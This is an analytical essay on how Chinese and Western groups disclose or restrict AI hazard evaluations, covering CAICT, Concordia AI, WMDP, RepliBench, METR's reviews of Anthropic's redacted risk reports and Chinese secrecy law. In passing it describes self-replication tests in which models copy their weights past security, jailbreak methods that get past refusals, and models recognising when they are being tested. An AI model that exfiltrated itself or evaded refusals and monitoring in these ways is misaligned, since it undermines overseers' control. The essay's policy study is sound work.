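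CAICT's November 2025 report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. CAICT may have tested for them and told only the ministry, or it may not have tested. The second explanation is more likely for 2025. According to CAICT's own report, Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasize frontier risks more. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also judged that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. They found a call for an "AI safety assessment system" in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that the standards committee TC260 helped to issue in September 2025. The committee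 has since moved on to version 3.0. Chinese evaluators therefore probably had few undisclosed findings on biological and chemical weapons in 2025, though version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark could produce more.

### Concordia AI's platform

Unlike CAICT, Concordia AI compares named model families on tests that other groups wrote and mostly published. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform opened in November 2025. The first report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control.

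For each area, the platform combines tests of capability and safety. The capability tests include WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge, CyBench's hacking puzzles, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology. The safety tests include SOSBench, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous scientific requests, StrongReject, which tries 31 methods of getting past refusals, and MASK, which tests honesty. Concordia AI uses the results to calculate a Capability Score and a Safety Score, then combines the two into a Risk Index. A model with high capability and few refusals gets a high index.

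The published findings include company and model names. The GPT and Claude families had stable, low indices in all four areas. The indices for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then fell on cyberattack, biology and chemistry. The index for xAI's Grok rose sharply on loss of control, and the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose sharply on biology. Chinese state media, including the *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper, covered the platform, which is evidence that Chinese testers don't have to hide unflattering results about Chinese companies. CAICT's commercial relations with the companies it tests explain its anonymity better than a general taboo does.

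Anyone who doubts one of the platform's scores can get most of the questions and run them on the same model. Reproducing a Risk Index also requires the formula and the weight of each test. The platform offers an interactive site and a full report for each period it covers, so it discloses much more of its method than CAICT does.

In the year before the first report, the best score on WMDP's cyber questions rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Models had certainly improved at hacking, but the questions are public, so contamination could explain part of both increases. CAICT's unpublished questions are better protected from this. If CAICT ran them on the models that Concordia AI names and published both sets of scores, readers could tell real progress from memorised answers, as they could with the 30 private questions in the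 biscuit test.

The reports have since become more alarming in some respects. Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, three weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The comparable increases in the first report were between 17% and 50%. A jump that large so soon after a new version is somewhat suspect, because PACEbench scores changed by a factor of two when the Shanghai laboratory changed the benchmark's tasks and weights. The rise can be treated as a change in the models only if both versions calculate the index in the same way.

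### What the companies disclose

Companies have the most to lose from a bad result, and until recently Chinese companies published little about hazards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). In December 2025, the index credited Z.ai, alongside xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with sharing more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still thought company disclosures fell short, and described outside reviews across the industry as far from independent.

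DeepSeek's main disclosure is the safety section of its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company tested R1 on public question sets and its own questions, in many languages and against attack prompts. It concluded that the model alone was moderately safe, roughly comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with DeepSeek's filtering system. But people who download R1 can run it without the filter. Outsiders can repeat the public part of the evaluation on the downloadable model, but they would need DeepSeek's own questions to repeat the rest.

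Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without any safety evaluation, and outside researchers tested it afterwards. Its successor, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July, with the weights (the files that let others run and modify a model) due by 27 July. British and American government testers jointly evaluated K3's hacking ability within days of its launch, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) refers to the weights as still to come.

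Z.ai instead delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that security partners vetted by Z.ai took part in the evaluation, which made this a form of gated access for those two weeks. The same article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

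Two weeks is enough time to find some weaknesses and train the model to refuse more requests. But the delay doesn't stop users from later training the refusals away, and Z.ai can't recall the files once people have them. The delay is weak evidence of caution, since Moonshot left eleven days between the launch of K3 and the target date for releasing its weights. The involvement of outside partners is better evidence. Outsiders could judge how much that involvement mattered if Z.ai published what the partners found and what it changed as a result. The news site TechNode (2026) described GLM-5.3 as an update focused partly on cybersecurity, with gains that came from further training of the same base model as GLM-5.2.

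Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. When it introduced the model on 24 October, a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Version 2.0 of the governance framework had recommended the same method for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data.

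On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the restricted model failed twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. It still did better than K3, so this release made Moonshot's open models more capable of hacking, though less than it might have without the restrictions. Because the company stated its aim in terms of the "absolute" frontier, it can keep improving its models' hacking skills without breaking its word, as long as someone else's model is ahead.

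Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Anyone can now measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks. The size of the reduction is much harder to check, because that requires both Moonshot's internal test and the unrestricted version of the model. Moonshot has good reason to keep that version private, but it could let an outside tester run the comparison on its premises and publish the result with the tester's name.

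## How Western groups restrict access to the same kinds of material

Chinese evaluators borrow several of their tests from American groups that had already decided what to leave out. The best documented example is WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge that both the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use.

### Filtering a test before releasing it

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The group came mainly from American universities, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They complained that existing hazard evaluations were private, so outsiders could do little to make models safer. They particularly wanted to encourage "unlearning", altering a trained model so that it loses dangerous knowledge but keeps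 the rest. Researchers who try this need a way to test whether the knowledge is gone.

A test of real weapons knowledge, together with its answer key, would serve as a weapons manual. Li and colleagues therefore asked about closely related knowledge, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics and single components, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to include, and added no material on how an attacker might release a pathogen.

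Subject experts then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and the group dropped those at once. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the group assessed the publication against American export controls, including the rules on arms.

The group removed 122 biosecurity questions, about 7% of the total, and published the other 1,520. It kept the 122 private and used them to check whether the public questions were too benign to be useful. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the questions therefore seems to have barely reduced the public set's usefulness to researchers. The comparison is rough,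 though, because a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points.

The answers are public too, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The number of questions also varies by version, so two WMDP scores are comparable only if both testers used the same one. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than Li and colleagues. Nearly half of the missing questions are about cybersecurity, where the experts had few worries about sensitive information, so concern about danger probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

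### Sharing the questions with vetted users

Filtering works badly when a test is meant to measure hard-to-find knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, and colleagues published one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Removing the hard-to-find knowledge would make it safe to publish but nearly useless, because its 322 questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, a skill virologists mostly learn at the bench and seldom write down.

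The group published the scores but shared the questions only with vetted parties such as AI developers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. The public could learn of this alarming result, from a model already on the market, without seeing the questions.

Companies use the virology test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a list of safety tests, apparently from xAI, that includes both this test and WMDP. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not have access to the virology test, and it isn't clear whether SecureBio refused a request or the laboratory never asked.

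Readers who can't see the questions depend on the developer to describe the test properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) shows that scores differ between two formats of the virology test. The model picks a single answer in one format, while in the other it must mark every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a guesser would be right one time in five in the first format and about one time in 32 in the second. A company that reports only "45% on the virology test" therefore leaves out the format, an essential detail it could include without revealing any virology.

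### Publishing the design but not every task

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure whether models could copy themselves without permission. The institute built 20 families of tasks covering four parts of the problem, which are obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. It published the design and the results, but not every task.

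The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine for the hardest versions. The tested models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long, and the institute concluded that they weren't yet a credible threat.

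"At least once in ten attempts" is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of them will pass about half the time. The institute published the rule, so readers can correct for this.

The published design also helps explain why Fudan University's researchers had reported such high success rates with weaker models a few months earlier. Fudan's agents ran on freely downloadable models, so they had no developer's security to defeat. The British RepliBench tasks included defeating that security, as well as paying for computers and proving one's identity. Readers can make this comparison without either group's agent code. Repeating RepliBench is harder, because another laboratory would have to rebuild the missing tasks and couldn't be sure its versions were equally difficult.

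### Leaving the data with a third party

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether AI could defeat these checks. The researchers, led by Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. They did not make any of the proteins. The screening software missed many of the redesigned proteins.

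The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. During that time, the team developed patches for the software and got them into use. Microsoft lists contributors from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which both sell DNA, so the firms that had to fix the problem knew about it before the public did. The patched software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. It still missed about 3%, which gave the team a reason to keep restricting the data.

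The team gave the sensitive files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Scientists who want the files apply to IBBIS with their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from summaries to the complete software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The scheme also has rules for releasing files when the danger has passed, and for handing them to another organisation if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted this arrangement instead of the open data it usually requires.

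In ordinary gated access, authors judge requests from people who may want to prove them wrong. Having IBBIS judge the requests avoids this problem, though the separation isn't complete, since an IBBIS employee, Tessa Alexanian, contributed to the paper. The arrangement is also expensive. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for it, which few university groups could do for a set of test questions. And because the AI tools are free, a skilled person could generate new versions without applying, so the restriction mostly protects against people who would need the finished files.

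NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar treatment for the tools themselves. NTI, the American non-profit that founded IBBIS, would sort the tools into four levels of risk and check users more strictly for riskier tools and fuller types of access. It also wants to keep access fair for legitimate researchers.

### What companies put in their system cards

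A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. For biological and chemical dangers, it typically lists the tests and the model's scores, but developers seldom publish the questions from tests they wrote themselves.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reveals little about its private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* criticises the description as too vague to interpret, since readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or do something harder. Publishing one sample question would help a good deal, and the other 32 could stay private. The test is also so small that if a model got 70% of the questions right, its true rate could be anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s in percent.

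The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is much easier to check. For chemistry, it names the test (WMDP), the number of questions (all 408 in the current version), the scoring software and the format. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test in an afternoon. But Beam's developers acknowledge that high accuracy on these questions doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. Private tests can measure that danger more directly because their questions can include hazardous details that public tests have to leave out. Developers therefore tend to offer either a weak public test or a stronger one that outsiders can't check.

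According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their private tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. Models have also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Transcripts would help outsiders judge whether a low score was real, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed ones might contain hazardous information. It suggests that companies share transcripts with evaluators after redacting sensitive passages that aren't central to the result.

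Companies also publish the levels of cyberattack ability that worry them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers in words. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI says it sets in advance the test performance that may indicate a model has reached a new tier. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, so a system card is unlikely ever to cover it properly.

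Some of this disclosure is now compulsory. Stelling and colleagues describe a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. The European Union's code of practice has developers give a detailed framework to the EU's AI Office. This is closer to the channel between Chinese companies and the state, though OpenAI also publishes a summary of its framework.

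The published frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, most of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

### What METR could see in the redacted evidence

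Anthropic produces a private version of its periodic risk reports and a redacted one for the public. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of the redactions. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence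 suggested.

Outside readers still can't see those examples, but they now know that the examples weaken the public account of monitoring. They can no longer assume, as they reasonably could before the review, that the missing passages on monitoring were trade secrets with no bearing on safety. They should trust the public account less, but they can't tell how much less because they don't know how many examples there were or how serious they were.

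METR's review relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and METR describes the work as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR changed some wording and clarified some points, but it didn't change its conclusions. A veto would have left no public trace, so one published critical review doesn't show how many a company would allow.

METR got better terms for its next project. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the missing evidence mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and possibly safety if faster AI development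 is itself dangerous, but it has nothing to do with weapons. METR printed a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The private report was again less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought a figure above two was plausible, but considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

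Outside readers can also catch plain mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate and relied partly on its own tests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. CAICT could add such a statement to its anonymous results at no risk to anyone.

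METR doesn't publish everything either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from those who are too friendly to the companies. Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came with a description of its methods but not the prompts or code.

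### Western tests released in full

Plenty of Western material is public without restrictions. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, from American universities, the Center for AI Safety and Microsoft, released HarmBench in February 2024. It contains 510 harmful requests on subjects including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. It also includes code for 18 methods of attacking an AI model, most of which automatically search for wording that gets past the model's refusals. The group published it all on GitHub under a licence that allows almost any use.

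The group released HarmBench to give researchers a common test, because they had been testing attacks and defences in incompatible ways and nobody could tell which worked best. The group also used it to develop a better way of training models to refuse harmful requests. The test requests come without answers, so they teach a reader little about weapons. The attack code is riskier, since anyone can use it against a model whose weights are public.

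*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities from a model could be too sensitive to share. Xue Lan of Tsinghua was among the senior researchers who helped plan the document, so this concern isn't only Western.

HarmBench came out a month before WMDP, and at least seven people, including Mazeika, worked on both. Three of them, Nathaniel Li, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks, also co-authored the Virology Capabilities Test with Götting a year later. These three therefore worked on one test for full release, one that was filtered and one for vetted users only. The danger of the contents can explain these differences in access, but nationality and type of institution cannot. The three tests range from requests without answers to expert knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

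### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between countries needs similar institutions and, as far as possible, similar material.

| Pair | Chinese release | Western release | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups, attack prompts | S-Eval: a small part at first. Flames: 1,000 of 2,251 prompts | HarmBench: everything | Western |
| State-funded laboratories, self-replication | Shanghai AI Lab: instruction, scores, four shortened records | RepliBench: design, scores, some of the tasks | Roughly equal |
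| Official testers | CAICT: grades, mostly without model names, and no questions | UK AI Security Institute: named models and some tests | Western |
| Companies | DeepSeek: a safety section. Moonshot: no evaluation with Kimi K2.5 | Anthropic and OpenAI: system cards, risk tiers, some outside reviews | Western on tests, Chinese on models |

The Chinese side is not clearly more open with its tests in any of these pairs. One would expect the opposite if Chinese groups released hazardous material by default and Western groups withheld it.

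The official testers differ widely in how much they disclose, but the gap was narrower two years ago. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it identified five models only by colours. It has since named models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K3, and it offers its evaluation software, Inspect, free to anyone. Both bodies have a reason to be discreet because they depend on companies that take part voluntarily. CAICT has an additional reason because it has commercial ties to the companies it tests.

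The law explains some of the difference between Chinese and Western companies, because California requires publication and China does not. Western practice also varies a lot, as the scores of Anthropic and Cohere show. Chinese companies partly make up for what they don't publish by releasing model weights. Anyone can run their own hazard evaluation on DeepSeek-R1, with its refusals intact or removed, whereas outsiders can test Claude only through Anthropic's service and with its safeguards in place.

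Type of institution predicts openness better than nationality. In both countries, university groups and research laboratories publish the most test material, and companies publish little of what they write themselves. HarmBench and S-Eval are closer in openness than HarmBench and Anthropic's 33 private questions, or PACEbench and CAICT's unpublished ones. But the evidence is four pairs of well-known cases, and the official testers fit the pattern less well because the British one behaves more like a research laboratory than like CAICT.

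Chinese and Western practice cannot be compared for the most dangerous material. Western researchers restricted access to the virology questions and the redesigned proteins more tightly than to anything else they made. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI used biology tests that others had made, so there is no Chinese decision about access to compare with SecureBio's.

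## Passing a Chinese institution's secrecy review

Researchers at a Chinese public university can't always choose for themselves between full, partial and gated release. A university that handles state secrets must check anything it plans to publish for those secrets and other protected information. This secrecy review may end with only a stamp on a one-page form, but the law behind it is broad enough to keep some hazard evaluations from being published at all.

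### State secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective 1 May. An English translation, the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". Officials must have identified them by a legal procedure, and only a limited number of people may know them for a given time. The listed subjects include science and technology, and anything else the national secrecy administration adds. The revision kept the law's original, broad definition, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

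The full Chinese text of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024) sets out who may assign each secrecy grade and how long it normally lasts. Translators differ on the English names of the two lower grades.

| Grade | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | State bodies that can assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and large-city |
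| Confidential | Some | 10 years | Central, provincial and large-city |

The science ministry and State Secrecy Bureau's *科学技术保密规定* (2015) contains more specific rules for research, under which officials should classify scientific work if a leak could weaken defence or policing, make Chinese technology less competitive, hold back long-term development, or harm the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations. A very capable hacking agent could qualify on either of the first two grounds. Reputation is the most awkward ground for evaluators, because a table showing that Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests than American ones arguably harms the country's image. But officials don't seem to read the rule that way, since state media covered Concordia AI's platform, which makes such comparisons.

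The 2015 rules also forbid officials to classify anything that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread is hard to control. This exempts much AI safety work from classification, including most of the material in PACEbench, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test.

In practice, officials decide what to classify by consulting a list of secret matters for each field. The secrecy bureau circulates these lists only to those concerned, and under its current classification rules, the *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), a list can itself be secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any list mentions AI models that find software flaws.

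### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a provision on work secrets. These are matters that state bodies and other institutions handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work. They aren't state secrets, but leaking them would do some harm. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the category is not clearly defined. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly concerns government bodies, and traces it to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which already required officials to keep work secrets.

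The State Council's implementing regulations have been in force since 1 September 2024. According to the copy posted by the petitions office of Yunyang county (云阳县信访办公室, 2024), each central ministry draws up a list of work secrets for its own field, and people responsible for a serious leak face discipline.

This provision fits CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, better than a university laboratory. There is no evidence that the ministry's list includes test results, but if it did, CAICT's staff would need permission to name the models that did badly.

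Universities can have a similar category. Northwest A&F University (西北农林科技大学) uses "internal matters" for information that isn't a state secret but is temporarily unsuitable for release. The university's secrecy committee also approves outside exchanges and publicity. A committee with these powers could withhold a hazard evaluation without calling it a state secret.

### Who can classify research, and when

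The head of an institution, or someone the head appoints, acts as its classification officer. A university's officer can classify new material only if a state body has delegated that power in writing, generally for no more than five years. A state body can delegate the power to institutions that do classified work for it or that regularly produce secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over three years. A university without the power must first protect the material and then ask a higher authority to decide whether to classify it.

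Under the 2015 rules, institutions should settle classification when they draw up a research plan, set up a programme, approve a project, evaluate its results and formally accept the finished work. The rules don't list submission to a journal. By the time a paper exists, the main decision has usually been made, and the review mostly checks whether the authors have included anything secret.

That final check is compulsory for staff with a security clearance and for papers from classified projects. More broadly, the State Secrets Law requires state bodies and institutions that handle state secrets to review any information they plan to release, and the implementing regulations require them to review each item before release. This requirement clearly covers a large university with defence contracts but probably not Concordia AI, although the general duty to keep state secrets applies to every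 organisation and citizen.

If material seems to meet the legal definition of a secret but is not on any list, the institution must give it a provisional grade, secure it and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have another ten working days to decide.

Officials can face discipline both for failing to classify a secret and for classifying something that isn't one, if the consequences are serious. But in practice a leaked secret can cause a scandal, while few people notice a paper that never appeared, so a nervous official has good reason to refuse permission to publish.

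### What universities and journals ask for

The most detailed university rules concern theses. At Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2021), a student who expects to use state secrets fills in an application, the supervisor proposes a secrecy grade, and the department's classification officer decides. If the department has no such officer, its head of secrecy work checks the application and the university's research administration decides. This must happen before the student presents a thesis proposal, and so before there are any results to judge. If the classified project belongs to an outside body, that body generally manages the secrecy and the supervisor signs a pledge.

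Under the rules of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院大学), theses should normally be public and avoid secrets where possible. But the university treats a thesis as classified if the work comes from a classified project, or if the content touches on state secrets even without such a project. The second condition could apply to an openly funded hazard evaluation. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (南京航空航天大学, 2021) has a narrower rule, accepting a classified thesis only if the student and supervisor both have clearance, an employer has sponsored the student, and the topic is classified and the student can't rewrite it to remove the secrets.

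For ordinary papers, the clearest documents come from journals. The *Journal of Radars* provides a one-sentence certificate, *保密审查证明* (2024), in which the first author's institution certifies that the paper and all related content, including data, algorithms and publicity material, contain no secrets and are fit for publication. The certificate therefore covers datasets and arguably code. The institution's secrecy office stamps and dates the form, which has no space for reasons or for the name of the person who read the paper, and requires nothing from the co-authors' institutions.

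Another journal asks for a similar stamp in its notice, *保密审查单* ("secrecy review form"), but accepts a pledge signed by all the authors if the review hasn't happened yet. In January 2026, *Data Acquisition and Processing* (数据采集与处理, 2026) repeated its rules in a confusing notice. It bans papers that contain state secrets, but also requires such papers to come with a stamped certificate that they contain none. Presumably the certificate is for papers on sensitive subjects.

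AI researchers mostly bypass this paperwork, because arXiv, GitHub and Hugging Face don't require a Chinese secrecy stamp. The legal duty still applies to what they post there. The 2015 rules ban state secrets from papers and publicity on the internet, and the implementing regulations cover any information an institution plans to release, which would include code and datasets. But no editor asks for a certificate, so a preprint gets reviewed only if the university insists or the authors ask. Tsinghua's thesis rules don't cover preprints, code or datasets.

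The national rules also set no deadline for reviewing an ordinary paper. The ten-day limits apply only once an institution has decided that something may be secret.

### One hacking test under two funders

Suppose a university team in Shanghai builds 100 hacking tasks with a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder. The project isn't classified, and nobody on the team has a clearance. Eighty of the tasks use published software flaws. The other 20 use flaws the team found, which also fall under separate rules on vulnerabilities. The team wants to release everything.

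The secrecy office would probably approve the form because the grant is civilian and the team has no clearances. It has no grounds to classify the 80 published flaws. If a careful reviewer worries about the agent code, the university gives the code a provisional secrecy grade and refers the question to Shanghai's secrecy authority. This takes up to 20 working days. If the authority classifies the agent, the team can still publish the rest, but may not be able to explain what is missing.

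The next year, the Ministry of State Security pays for a second version with harder tasks. The ministry can classify material within its own field, and it grades the project confidential at the start, marking the agent and the choice of tasks as the secret parts. Under the 2025 rules, the university applies the ministry's grade to anything that summarises, edits or spells out the secret content, and it needs no classification power of its own to do so. As far as the rules allow a prediction, these are the likely results.

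| Artefact | Civilian grant | Security ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from published flaws | Pass | The flaws stay public, but the selection is secret |
| Agent code | Probably passes, perhaps after four weeks | Secret |
| Attack prompts | Probably pass | Secret if they reveal how the agent works |
| Transcripts | Probably pass | Secret, because they show the agent at work |
| Scores | Pass | Probably secret, as a summary of secret work |
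| General scoring method | Passes | Publishable after review |

Even under the civilian grant, the transcripts could also become secret as a collection, because thousands of harmless records might together reveal a weakness that no single record does. The 2025 rules require institutions to protect such a collection and refer it to the central body responsible for the field.

Scores are normally the safest part of an evaluation to publish, and publishing only the results is the usual compromise when the material is dangerous. A classified project may not be able to do this, because its scores summarise what the classified agent can do.

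The ministry can't take the first version back. The 2015 rules bar officials from classifying what is already public and require them to declassify secrets early if they have spread too widely to contain. The second version could stay secret for ten years, by which time its tasks would be mainly of historical interest. The university would also have to review it again before releasing it.

To an outsider, the team would seem to have published a good test and then lost interest. Research often stops because students graduate or grants run out, so an outsider couldn't tell from the lack of further papers that the work had become secret.

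### The COVID-19 precedent

China has imposed central review on a whole research subject at least once. In April 2020, CNN reported on notices that Fudan University and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed. The notices required papers on the origin of the COVID-19 virus to pass a university committee, then the education ministry, and then a task force under the State Council before submission to a journal. Other papers on the disease needed only the university committee's approval. In December 2020, the Associated Press reported, citing internal documents, that research on the virus's origin needed the task force's approval before publication.

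Such a system can appear quickly. The government put this one in place within months of the outbreak by sending instructions to universities, without needing a new law. Fudan, whose researchers later published the self-replication papers, was one of the universities that received the instructions.

China's vetting of papers on the origin of COVID-19 is a weak guide to how it treats AI papers now. The government acted in an emergency, when countries were disputing who was to blame for the pandemic. The university committees considered matters such as academic value and timing, which have little to do with the legal definition of a state secret. The reports describe what the notices required but don't establish how many papers officials blocked. Some work was still published. Chinese researchers posted a preprint on samples from the Wuhan market in February 2022, and *Nature* published the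 study the following year. There seems to be no comparable notice about AI.

### Does the review change AI hazard papers?

No AI hazard evaluation seems to have a public record of being refused, such as a letter from the secrecy office or an author's account, which would be the best evidence. The 2015 rules show that secrecy keeps some scientific papers out of journals. Under those rules, institutions are supposed to judge such papers fairly and not deny their authors awards or promotion. But the rules cover all of science and were written long before anyone tested chatbots for self-replication.

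There also seem to be no public accounts from Chinese AI safety researchers of dropping a topic or cutting a passage because they expected trouble, though people who censor themselves out of caution are unlikely to announce it. The closest evidence is a warning to companies from the law firm Winston & Strawn that people who review documents in China tend to be cautious, because officials may classify information after the fact. A university secrecy officer faces a similar risk, but advice to foreign companies is weak evidence of what happens in a computer science department.

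The rest is inferred from missing files. Those gaps don't clearly point to secrecy, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports leave out harmless material as well as hacking instructions.

The researchers' published findings are better evidence. If Fudan reviewed its self-replication papers, or the Shanghai laboratory reviewed its chemistry scores for named models, that institution approved findings that a cautious official could easily have blocked. The laboratory's second risk report also came out two weeks after the last test, and the full procedure for doubtful cases can take longer than that.

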